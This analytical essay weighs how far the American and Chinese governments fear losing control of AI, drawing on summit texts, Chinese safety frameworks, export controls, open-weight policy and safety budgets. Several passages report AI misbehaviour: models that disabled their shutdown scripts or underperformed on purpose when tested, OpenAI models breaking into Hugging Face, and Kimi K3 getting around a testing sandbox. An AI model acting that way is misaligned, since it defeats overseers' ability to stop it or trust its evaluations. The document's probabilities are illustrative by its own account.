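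Suppose ten governments are negotiating a text whose strength runs from 0 (good wishes) to 10 (inspectors in data centres). Eight would sign a text as strong as 7, one would go no higher than 4, and one no higher than 2. A host who wants all ten signatures has to settle for a 2, but could get a 7 by going ahead without the two reluctant governments. All ten signatures on the weak text look the same, so an outsider can't tell which governments wanted a stronger one.

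Signing a summit declaration commits a government to very little. Its leader gets a photograph and some credit for acting responsibly, and no court enforces the text. A government that sincerely fears losing control of AI is therefore about as likely to sign as one that doesn't, which means the likelihood ratio of a signature is close to 1. Analysts learn more when a government risks friction with others or commits resources, such as by refusing to sign, attaching a reservation to one clause, disputing a word, voting against its allies, or sending senior or expert staff to the follow-up meetings.

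### What the two governments have signed

| Text | United States | China | Names loss of control? | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Security Council statement, July 2023 | Not involved | Own statement | Yes, in substance | Nothing |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Nearly | Keep identifying risks and meeting |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Yes, in substance | Nothing binding |
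| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | No | Keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, with no checks |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | No | Nothing binding |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | No | Nothing; cooperation is voluntary |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Yes, by name | Companies promise shutdown mechanisms; no deadlines |

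China alone chose the wording of its 2023 statement. Zhang Jun, then its ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council's first meeting on AI that the technology must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a pause button at critical moments. That is close to the second half of the definition of loss of control. In the same speech he accused an unnamed developed country of obstructing other people's technology in pursuit of hegemony, so the warning was not his only message. The speech still shows that Chinese diplomats were using this vocabulary three years before the *Qiushi* essay.

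At Bletchley Park in England that November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a much more cautious phrase, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Six months later in Seoul, ministers went further and described models that might evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission. China took part in the session but did not sign the ministers' statement.

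China's refusal in May 2024 is weak evidence about what it fears, because its conduct later that year suggests it may have had reasons unrelated to the specific danger described in the text. In September, again in Seoul, about 60 countries endorsed a blueprint on military AI that called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and China declined to join them. Two months later, in Lima, Xi agreed with Joe Biden that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the point. Beijing therefore can't have objected to the idea itself in September. It may have disliked something else in the blueprint, disliked joining texts drafted by America's allies, or preferred to make the concession to Washington directly.

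The Lima statement deals with the decision to use nuclear weapons, which people might hand over to a machine. A government could fully keep its promise and still lose control of an AI system that has no connection to those weapons.

Refusing to sign a statement can also mean opposite things for different governments. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris summit statement of February 2025, which contained little on safety. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. British officials complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Any government can invent a principled reason for not signing, but Britain's still seems fairly credible because its government signed the blunter Paris Call in 2026.

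America's record since then suggests a dislike of international rules. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay voting no. Most American allies voted yes, as did China and Russia. About a week later the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, and at the same summit Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His statement was consistent with signing because the declaration set no binding rules. The UN vote is the best evidence here because it set the United States against its allies, but it mainly shows the administration's view of the UN. An administration that feared losing control of AI might have wanted the scientists' advice despite its view of the UN, so the vote counts slightly against such a fear.

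China has also taken a different position from a close partner. In November 2024, Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against a resolution on military AI in a UN committee. But the resolution did little more than ask governments for their views, so China risked very little by not opposing it.

### The Paris Call

Signatories of the declaration from the event Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026 call for common methods for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to misuse and to "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

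The firmest promise in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) comes from developers, who commit to mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. This addresses whether people can stop a system, but it leaves out open-weight models once they are on other people's computers. That exclusion must have made signing easier for Mistral, a French developer that releases such models. Governments promised less. They agreed to give whistleblowers safe channels and recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

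In the Dutch version and in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agree on the urgency of results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the same sentence without "verification". The publication times don't settle which wording came first. A government or company that had the word removed probably worries about inspection, whereas a signatory that had it added cared enough about verification to reopen a finished sentence. Until the order is known, the difference only suggests where to make further inquiries.

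The lists of signatories also differ. Canada's has six governments, and the Dutch one has nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Canada described the declaration as still open to endorsements, so a government missing on Monday may just not have signed yet. There was similar confusion about France in September, when leaders of more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France had not signed, but a list that circulated a day later included it. Seven weeks later, Macron hosted a declaration that cited the September call with approval.

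The United States and China are absent from the Paris Call, but that doesn't necessarily mean they refused to join. Even if they did refuse, they would probably have done so whatever their leaders thought about AI escaping human control. Washington had been avoiding international commitments on AI for nearly two years, and Beijing often avoids texts drafted by America's allies.

### The Trump-Xi talks of September 2026

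A follow-up mechanism takes up officials' time, so who attends is useful evidence. Trump and Xi agreed in May to open official talks on AI. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported in July that the dates were not yet set. The two sides held the first session as part of the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent pressed for an incident channel in meetings with Chinese officials that same month.

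Trade negotiators suit a bargain over chips and tariffs. Governments that wanted to learn how to stop a model that had escaped human control would send people who test models, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on one side and perhaps CAICT on the other. Their attendance at later sessions would be better evidence of concern than anything in the September communiqués.

Asking for talks may make a government look weak. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked because it feared Beijing was pulling ahead, and they pointed to AI partnerships that China had just made with 28 countries. A government that expects its rival to gloat has some reason not to ask unless it wants something. But that could be protection for its intellectual property, which was also on the agenda.

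The two governments published separate accounts of the September summit. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), both include an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", another session by the end of November, and a channel for AI incidents. Because both sides published the same commitments, an analyst can assume they actually agreed to them.

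The commitments are thin. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) calls the Chinese statement light on details. (The next item on the list, two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta, is rather more specific.)

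A channel is also useful only if governments are willing to answer it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The new channel would be most informative if China or the United States used it to warn promptly about one of its own models, because the sender would be disclosing something embarrassing to its rival.

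The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's list uses the old name throughout, including for an "AI Dialogue", and its foreign ministry said only that it respected Trump's choice. The most likely explanation is that American officials reported a courtesy as an agreement. The discrepancy is minor, but it is useful evidence of how they report meetings.

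China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave a narrower account of what the leaders wanted to prevent. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports him saying that they would jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, neither of which is loss of control. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Wang talked about human control in October, when he met the columnist Thomas Friedman and another visiting American. Chinese officials therefore readily mention human control when speaking for themselves, but Wang did not list it among the things that Trump had accepted.

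### Shenzhen and the missing guardrails

Expectations for the November meeting were higher. On 10 November Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting Trump announced "joint guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) called them "minimum guardrails" and reported that the two leaders had shared a strong interest in superintelligence, without defining the term.

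China's record of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The record reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but on AI it reports only Xi's view of what they should do. It mentions no guardrails, exchange on testing or military pledge. It quotes Trump on Taiwan and on keeping up momentum, but not on AI.

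Bessent described the military AI agreement in three different ways in a single interview carried by AsiaOne. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and then that no major operation should be *launched* without a human. The first version would cover an AI that sorts supply requests, while the last would allow AI to run a campaign after a general had started it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

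### When only one side reports an agreement

An agreement that appears in one government's account may be real, or may be a polite conversation that one side has promoted, or may hardly have happened. Suppose an analyst starts by giving these three possibilities equal chances. With invented numbers for how likely each is to produce an American announcement and a Chinese silence:

| What happened in the room | Chance the US announces an agreement | Chance China's record omits it | Estimate after the announcement | Estimate after both |
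|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agreed | 0.9 | 0.3 | 60% | 33% |
| They discussed it without agreeing | 0.5 | 0.9 | 33% | 55% |
| It barely came up | 0.1 | 1.0 | 7% | 12% |

Trump's announcement nearly doubles the chance of a real agreement, and the omission of the guardrails from China's record brings it back to where it started. The analyst has still gained some confidence that the subject came up. If China's record had included the guardrails too, the chance of a real agreement would have been about 93%.

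The result depends mostly on the 0.3. It could be higher, because Chinese records of meetings are short and Beijing may prefer not to publish terms that officials are still negotiating. This record appeared on the evening of the meeting, probably before Trump said anything in public about guardrails, so it shouldn't be read as a denial. But Xi had been asking for human control of AI since July, so Beijing would have had good reason to mention the American president's agreement. Beijing also reported the Lima promise in 2024. On balance, 0.3 seems fair, though perhaps too high.

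After the May summit, the White House claimed that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea, but Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. In September, China's own list included a softer agreement on Iran, that it should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, but did not include North Korea. The American claim about Iran went further than the Chinese position but had some basis, and the same may prove true of the claim about guardrails.

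The omission of the guardrails is evidence of how far Beijing is willing to be held to a promise, not of whether it fears losing control of AI. If Xi did agree to guardrails and his officials left them out, they were avoiding a commitment that Americans could quote back at them, which a government might do whether or not it was afraid. If he didn't agree, he may have thought the proposal too vague, or suspected that the guardrails would mostly restrain Chinese companies.

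Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If both governments then publish the same sentence about guardrails, that would settle whether they reached an agreement. The details would reveal more about whether they fear AI escaping human control. One such detail would be a definition of a reportable incident that covers a model escaping its own developer, because neither government needs that clause to manage its rivalry with the other.

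## Domestic rules and their enforcement

A government can sign a summit declaration without affecting companies at home. Regulating its own companies usually requires a greater sacrifice, depending on the kind of rule. A voluntary framework takes little more than time to draft, while a technical standard requires companies to run tests. A binding regulation lets officials refuse a product, which slows an industry the government is trying to promote. The government sacrifices the most when it enforces a rule against a company it badly wants to succeed.

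The table gives invented probabilities that a government would have each kind of measure, aimed specifically at AI acting outside human control:

| Measure | If it fears losing control | If it does not | Likelihood ratio if the measure exists | Likelihood ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Technical standard | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Binding regulation | 0.4 | 0.12 | 3.3 | 0.68 |
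| Enforcement against a favoured company | 0.15 | 0.015 | 10 | 0.86 |

On these numbers, the lack of a framework would count heavily against the fear, while the lack of a punishment hardly counts at all. (Nobody should multiply the rows together, because a government that takes one of these steps is more likely to take the next, whatever its reasons.)

On loss of control, China has taken the first step and started on the second. Its binding rules mostly deal with other dangers.

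### Three versions of one framework

China's safety frameworks come from TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, the internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among 26 risks, under ethics, alongside discrimination and changing attitudes to having children. The official English text says there is a risk of AI trying to seize control from people. The Chinese text is less definite, and The Straits Times translates it as a risk that "could not be ruled out". The framework's only technical remedy for this risk is emergency controls for AI in government departments, infrastructure and other key sectors. It prescribes the same remedy for AI's disruption of the traditional social order.

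The wording has changed a good deal since:

| | September 2024 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Future AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control | Much the same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Some models have already resisted shutdown, hidden their abilities and broken into real systems |
| Place in the text | Last risk on the list | Also a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control" | The same principle, plus an entry among the flaws of models themselves |
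| New remedy | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers and "one-click control" | A nine-page annex on managing the risks of agents |

The 2025 remedies were the first to suit the danger, because they concerned whether anyone could stop a misbehaving system. Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the circuit breakers were for extreme situations, and that the committee also wanted people to keep the final decision at critical stages.

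TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes a boxed passage about models that altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down, and others that deliberately underperformed once they noticed they were being tested. It concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt these systems and whether safety tests work. In 2024, a sentence near the front of the framework promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By 2026, that sentence also covered risks to "human survival and development".

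This is good evidence that Chinese technical officials understand the problem. It is weaker evidence that they fear it, because the incidents had been in the news and any competent committee would have covered them. Innovative development is still the first priority in the same opening pages.

Thorbecke discounted the 2026 version because it seemed written for Western readers. A year earlier, Sheehan and Singer had concluded that Framework 2.0 was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, partly because the CAC released it during China's annual cybersecurity week. According to Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026), the new version came out at the opening of the same event. All three versions have appeared in the first half of September, so the usual schedule adequately explains the 2026 date, even though it fell ten days before Xi went to the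 White House.

None of the three is law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in Huaqiao Wang's *News 1+1: AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026), called the framework a yardstick that regulators can measure companies against even though it isn't mandatory. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding rules after its generative AI measures, and was using the yearly updates to keep its influence.

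So it matters which parts of the framework become standards. Sheehan and Singer found that the standards completed by October 2025 included rules for labelling AI-generated content, which address the older concern about information. A standards body also issued guidelines for AI emergencies, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that they mention frontier risks only briefly. One likely reason appears in *AI Safety in China #24*, which reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI might escape control but ranked the danger as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. Chinese officials have behaved much as they would if they agreed with that ranking.

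### Agents, pre-release tests and a promised law

In May 2026 the CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times reports that developers must get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should have the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the security risks. In a Q&A that Sinocism translated, a CAC official listed privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control" as risks.

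Blocking and recovery are close to what the strict definition requires. But the official's first example of an agent was a mobile phone assistant, and one that booked the wrong flights would count as out of control in the loose sense. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes the aim as orderly growth under the "AI plus" programme. Two of the three issuing bodies mainly want AI to spread, so their agreement to any restriction is mildly informative. The restriction is weak, though, because the document is a set of "implementation opinions", which Chinese ministries use to set a direction and which carry no penalties of their own.

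China does have a mandatory test before release, and it is mostly about content. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment before it opens a public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. TC260's 2024 standard for these assessments, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, lists 31 risks:

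- 8 concern content that offends against "core socialist values", such as incitement to subversion.
- 9 concern discrimination.
- 5 concern commercial wrongdoing, such as stealing trade secrets.
- 7 concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation.
- 2 concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services.

The first two groups make up 17 of the 31 items, or 55%. No item covers autonomous behavior, such as a model copying itself, deceiving its testers or resisting shutdown. The count doesn't show how much time examiners spend on each item, and no official breakdown of that seems to be public.

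The timing of the test may matter even more than the list. A company has to take the test before opening a service to the public, so a model that runs only inside a laboratory does not have to be tested. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. If a Chinese model did the same during its developer's testing, the break-in would happen before the mandatory assessment.

State testers have started to include loss of control in their safety tests. On 10 February 2026 CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, released a new version of its safety benchmark. The old version had three parts, covering content, resistance to attack and safety in use. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes three additions, one of which, "frontier safety", includes deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. Loss of control is therefore only part of one of the six categories,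 and a company can release a model that scores badly on the benchmark.

A statute could change this, but Concordia AI says the AI clause that lawmakers added when they revised the Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements. In its 2026 legislative plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster work on a law for the "healthy development" of AI, according to *Standardising Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents*. In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into such a law. Experts have written their own drafts, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered in October.

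A government can promise to research a law without committing itself to much. An analyst on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought Beijing had raised AI safety as something to think through but had not made up its mind, and the slow progress fits that view. If a bill does come, its details will be worth reading. In 2024, TC260 suggested that the state should register AI systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity. A law that required this registration before public release would catch a dangerous model in the laboratory. Such a rule would be of little use to a censor, because nobody outside the laboratory can yet read what the model writes.

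### The companies Beijing has stopped

There is no public case of the Chinese government stopping or delaying a company because its AI might escape human control. Beijing is willing to hurt its leading companies for other reasons. Singer and Sheehan list the last-minute suspension of Ant Group's share offering, a $2.8 billion fine on Alibaba for monopolistic practices, and an investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi right after it listed in the United States. In spring 2026 the government blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes AI agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. The Manus case concerned who would own a strategic asset, regardless of whether its product could be controlled.

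This record makes the lack of an enforcement case over loss of control somewhat more telling, because officials who were frightened enough would know how to act. They had an occasion to do so in August, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a British testing sandbox, but there was no public sign of any penalty. The company released a successor, K3.1 Pro, in October and made its weights public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

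Regulators may have spoken to Moonshot privately. Chinese companies rarely disclose such conversations, while an American company that receives an order may announce it the same day. The lack of a public record is therefore weaker evidence about Beijing than it would be about Washington.

The nearest Chinese case is a company's voluntary delay. Z.ai, a developer also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay to cybersecurity risk. Z.ai was worried about hackers rather than about losing control of the model, which had found flaws in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software.

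### Washington's measures of June 2026

The American government took two steps that month, one mild and one drastic. The mild one was an executive order of 2 June, which called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. By August the White House had settled the details of a testing programme and invited Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part, AI Governance Weekly (2026) reported. The programme belongs on the lowest rung with the Chinese frameworks. Like the Chinese tests, it does nothing about a model that misbehaves in the laboratory months before release, since officials get access at most 30 days ahead.

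The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ten days after the order. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls Washington's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June.

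The government never published the letter, so most of what is known about its grounds comes from Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports the company's account that the letter cited "national security authorities" and that the concern was jailbreaks, which are ways to get around the safeguards against misuse. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters described a wider concern in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse such models. The stated grounds were therefore misuse and, to a slightly lesser extent, rivalry, and they did not include loss of control.

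The terms of the letter support the same conclusion. Americans could have kept using both models if Anthropic had been able to distinguish them from foreign users. A government worried that a model might escape its operators' control would have restricted it for everyone or asked for better containment, since such a model is no safer when its operators are American.

For a Chinese analyst, an act from the top of the ladder therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 or slightly less. Anthropic may not even have counted as a favoured company. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the letter as part of a push to rein the company in. But DW reported that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests that they weren't acting only on a quarrel with one firm. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce under secretary,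 told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and hadn't needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The analyst would still learn something from the episode about what Washington can do. Within a day, one department had led a top laboratory to withdraw its two best models. Lawyers dispute whether export law covers this, but an administration that did come to fear losing control of AI would have a precedent.

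### Permission to publish weights

China's tolerance of open-weight models is probably the best domestic evidence that its government does not sincerely fear AI escaping human control, because developers cannot recall these models once they are released. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

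The regulators know the risks of open models. In Framework 3.0, TC260 wrote that users may remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms and that no one can repair every copy at once. It also criticized closed models, saying that their makers set the rules alone and leave outsiders little to audit. The 2025 version had already mentioned the risks of open models, but the only remedy it proposed was more assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another.

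A state may fear AI that escapes control and still fear dependence on foreign closed models more. DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes the American chip controls of October 2022 and the release of ChatGPT a month later as a double shock to Chinese developers. The letter to Anthropic then showed every foreign government how quickly Washington could cut off a closed model. Open weights offer a way around some of these restrictions. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, Beijing also values them for helping its domestic chip industry and spreading Chinese technical standards to developing countries.

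Under the reply, permitting open release is still evidence against the fear, but much weaker evidence, as some more invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a government without the fear would permit open release with probability 0.95. If a frightened government with no other motives would permit it with probability 0.2, the likelihood ratio is 0.21, and an analyst who began with a 50% credence that the government is afraid would drop to 17%. If dependence and the other motives raise that 0.2 to 0.6, the ratio is 0.63 and the analyst drops only to 39%.

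The wish to avoid depending on American models, however, explains why China wants its own models better than why it gives them away. A ministry in Beijing would be just as safe from an American cut-off if it used a closed model from Alibaba, or an open one that only Chinese institutions could download. The reasons for worldwide release must also include influence and money. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* lists goodwill, investors and talent among the benefits, and points out that companies short of chips struggle to serve users while also training their next models. A government that accepted a risk of losing control of AI for those benefits could still believe in the risk, but it couldn't be giving it much priority.

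The policy may be changing. From June 2026 the commerce ministry led closed-door talks with companies on limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, open and closed, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. One option was to keep the most capable future models in China. China had new AI export controls by late October, though Concordia AI judged that they did not mean the end of open-weight releases. On the Sinica Podcast, an analyst from the consultancy Trivium said officials were balancing competitiveness, cybersecurity and controllability.

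A foreign analyst needs to know which of those three prompted a restriction. If Beijing keeps a model at home because it is valuable, the decision resembles the American letter and reveals as little about whether the government fears losing control of AI. If it keeps the weights private because the model tried to evade shutdown in a test, and accepts losing foreign users, the decision is hard to explain commercially.

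Leading American models are mostly closed because the companies chose to keep them closed and make money by doing so. A Chinese analyst would therefore be wrong to treat closed American models as a sign that the US government is cautious about AI.

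## Spending and research on AI safety

Analysts like budgets as evidence because a government can spend each dollar only once. If it pays scientists to study whether people can stop an advanced AI system, it gives up something else it could have bought, probably something another ministry wanted badly. It can't recover the money, and it usually has to defend the spending again every year.

Budgets for AI "safety" can include work unrelated to losing control of AI. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from a human rights group, describes research showing that China has increasingly built political requirements into its technical standards for generative AI, inside frameworks for safety and security. Chinese spending on AI *anquan* (safety or security) may therefore pay for better censorship filters. Reliability work causes a milder form of this confusion in both countries. If a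 ministry relabelled a $100 million programme to reduce factory robot errors as "AI safety", foreign analysts would record a large new commitment even though no new research had been done.

Secret spending can make a government look less or more concerned about AI safety than it is. A government that fears losing control of AI might do its most serious safety work in a classified laboratory, where its rival would not see it. A government might also hide far larger spending on military AI, which would make its published safety budget look like a bigger share of its AI spending than it is.

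Converting Chinese budgets into dollars also tends to understate how much work they buy, because salaries in Beijing are well below those in San Francisco. As a hypothetical example, $10 million pays for 20 researchers for a year if each costs $500,000 with equipment, but 80 if each costs $125,000. Work that needs advanced chips is an exception, because export controls have made those chips scarce in China.

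### Three public bodies

The American testing centre was the AI Safety Institute under Joe Biden, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. China's self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

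| | CnAISDA (China) | AI Security Institute (Britain) | CAISSI (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | No public figure | About $80 million | Up to $10 million |
| Staff | A network of existing institutions | More than 100 technical staff | Very small, with no permanent head |
| Power to block a model | None | None | None |
| Access to models | No known testing arrangement of its own | Voluntary, often before release | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release under the June 2026 order |

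Britain spends the most of the three, although it develops the least frontier AI. That may reflect real concern, but the choice was also easier for the British government because funding tests of American models does not slow down a leading British company.

The American centre has had stronger support in Congress than its proposed funding suggests. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to put the centre into law, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the centre would need. He argued that the centre had too many responsibilities for its budget, which is different from arguing that AI might escape control.

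The centre lost one director within days of hiring them in April and the next within months. It also stopped publishing its research, which led Congress to ask questions in August. In October the White House planned to have three senior officials from the centre report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried, that politics might now influence the findings. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. A Chinese analyst can't tell from the reorganisation whether the White House intended to influence the findings or strengthen the centre, and without published tests it is hard to find out whether the centre checks for models that evade their operators.

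CnAISDA is even harder to assess. Its Chinese name means roughly "China AI Development and *Anquan* Research Network", but its English name puts safety first and calls it an association. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted the launch, days before the Paris summit, as a bid for inclusion after other countries had formed a network of safety institutes without China. That motive alone would have been enough reason to launch it. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, CnAISDA hosted the first plenary on AI safety, where, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned about misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

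*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, lists CnAISDA as an encouraging sign and names the scientists Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng among the association's leaders. MIRI is an American institute that wants superintelligence research halted. The memo includes many quotations but no budgets, so its case that China is serious about AI safety rests on statements, some of them from scientists who were alarmed before the association existed.

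China does some testing too. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* identified several government-linked bodies that do similar work to the American and British institutes. Shanghai's city government set up a safety laboratory in July 2024 and Beijing's did the same in September, though by the end of the year Concordia AI had seen no news of the Shanghai laboratory's work. In 2026 the Beijing AI Safety Institute produced a tool for auditing the security of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. CAICT, the industry ministry's institute, is probably the closest match for CAISI. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how it invites companies to register for its safety tests, so its access also depends on companies volunteering.

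China's legal powers sit with a separate body, the CAC, which can block a service from opening to the public. A line-by-line comparison of CnAISDA and CAISSI is misleading because CnAISDA mainly represents China in diplomacy, while CAISSI is a small laboratory.

### Grants and a rough ratio

Most public research money reaches universities as grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is a major federal funder of AI research, and NSF's *Super Intelligence* lists its aims as new discoveries, useful knowledge for American enterprise, and a workforce that will keep the country ahead. That summary does not mention safety, but in 2023 the NSF and the charity Open Philanthropy announced $10.9 million in grants for research on safe learning systems. China's main equivalent, the National Natural Science Foundation, funds much of the country's university science, but no total for its AI safety spending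 seems to be public.

The most useful figure would be public money for research on loss of control, divided by public money for making AI more capable. China publishes neither number. A crude American version is possible, using CAISSI's $10 million as the numerator. For the denominator, Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports the pledge that the title describes:

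$10 million ÷ $5,000 million = 0.002, or 0.2%

That is one dollar for every $500, and both halves could be badly wrong.

- CAISSI's work also covers cybersecurity and biological weapons. If a tenth of it concerns loss of control, the numerator is $1 million and the ratio 0.02%.
- Other agencies give grants. Allowing a generous $20 million for those, and counting everything CAISSI does, raises the numerator to $30 million.
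- The pledge may cover several years. Spread over five, it comes to $1 billion a year, and with the larger numerator the ratio is 3%.
- The pledge pays scientists to use AI, which isn't quite the same as making AI more capable. It also omits military AI, which would push the ratio down, perhaps a long way.

The true figure is probably between 0.02% and 3%, though military spending could take it below 0.02%. That range is wide, but even 3% is small.

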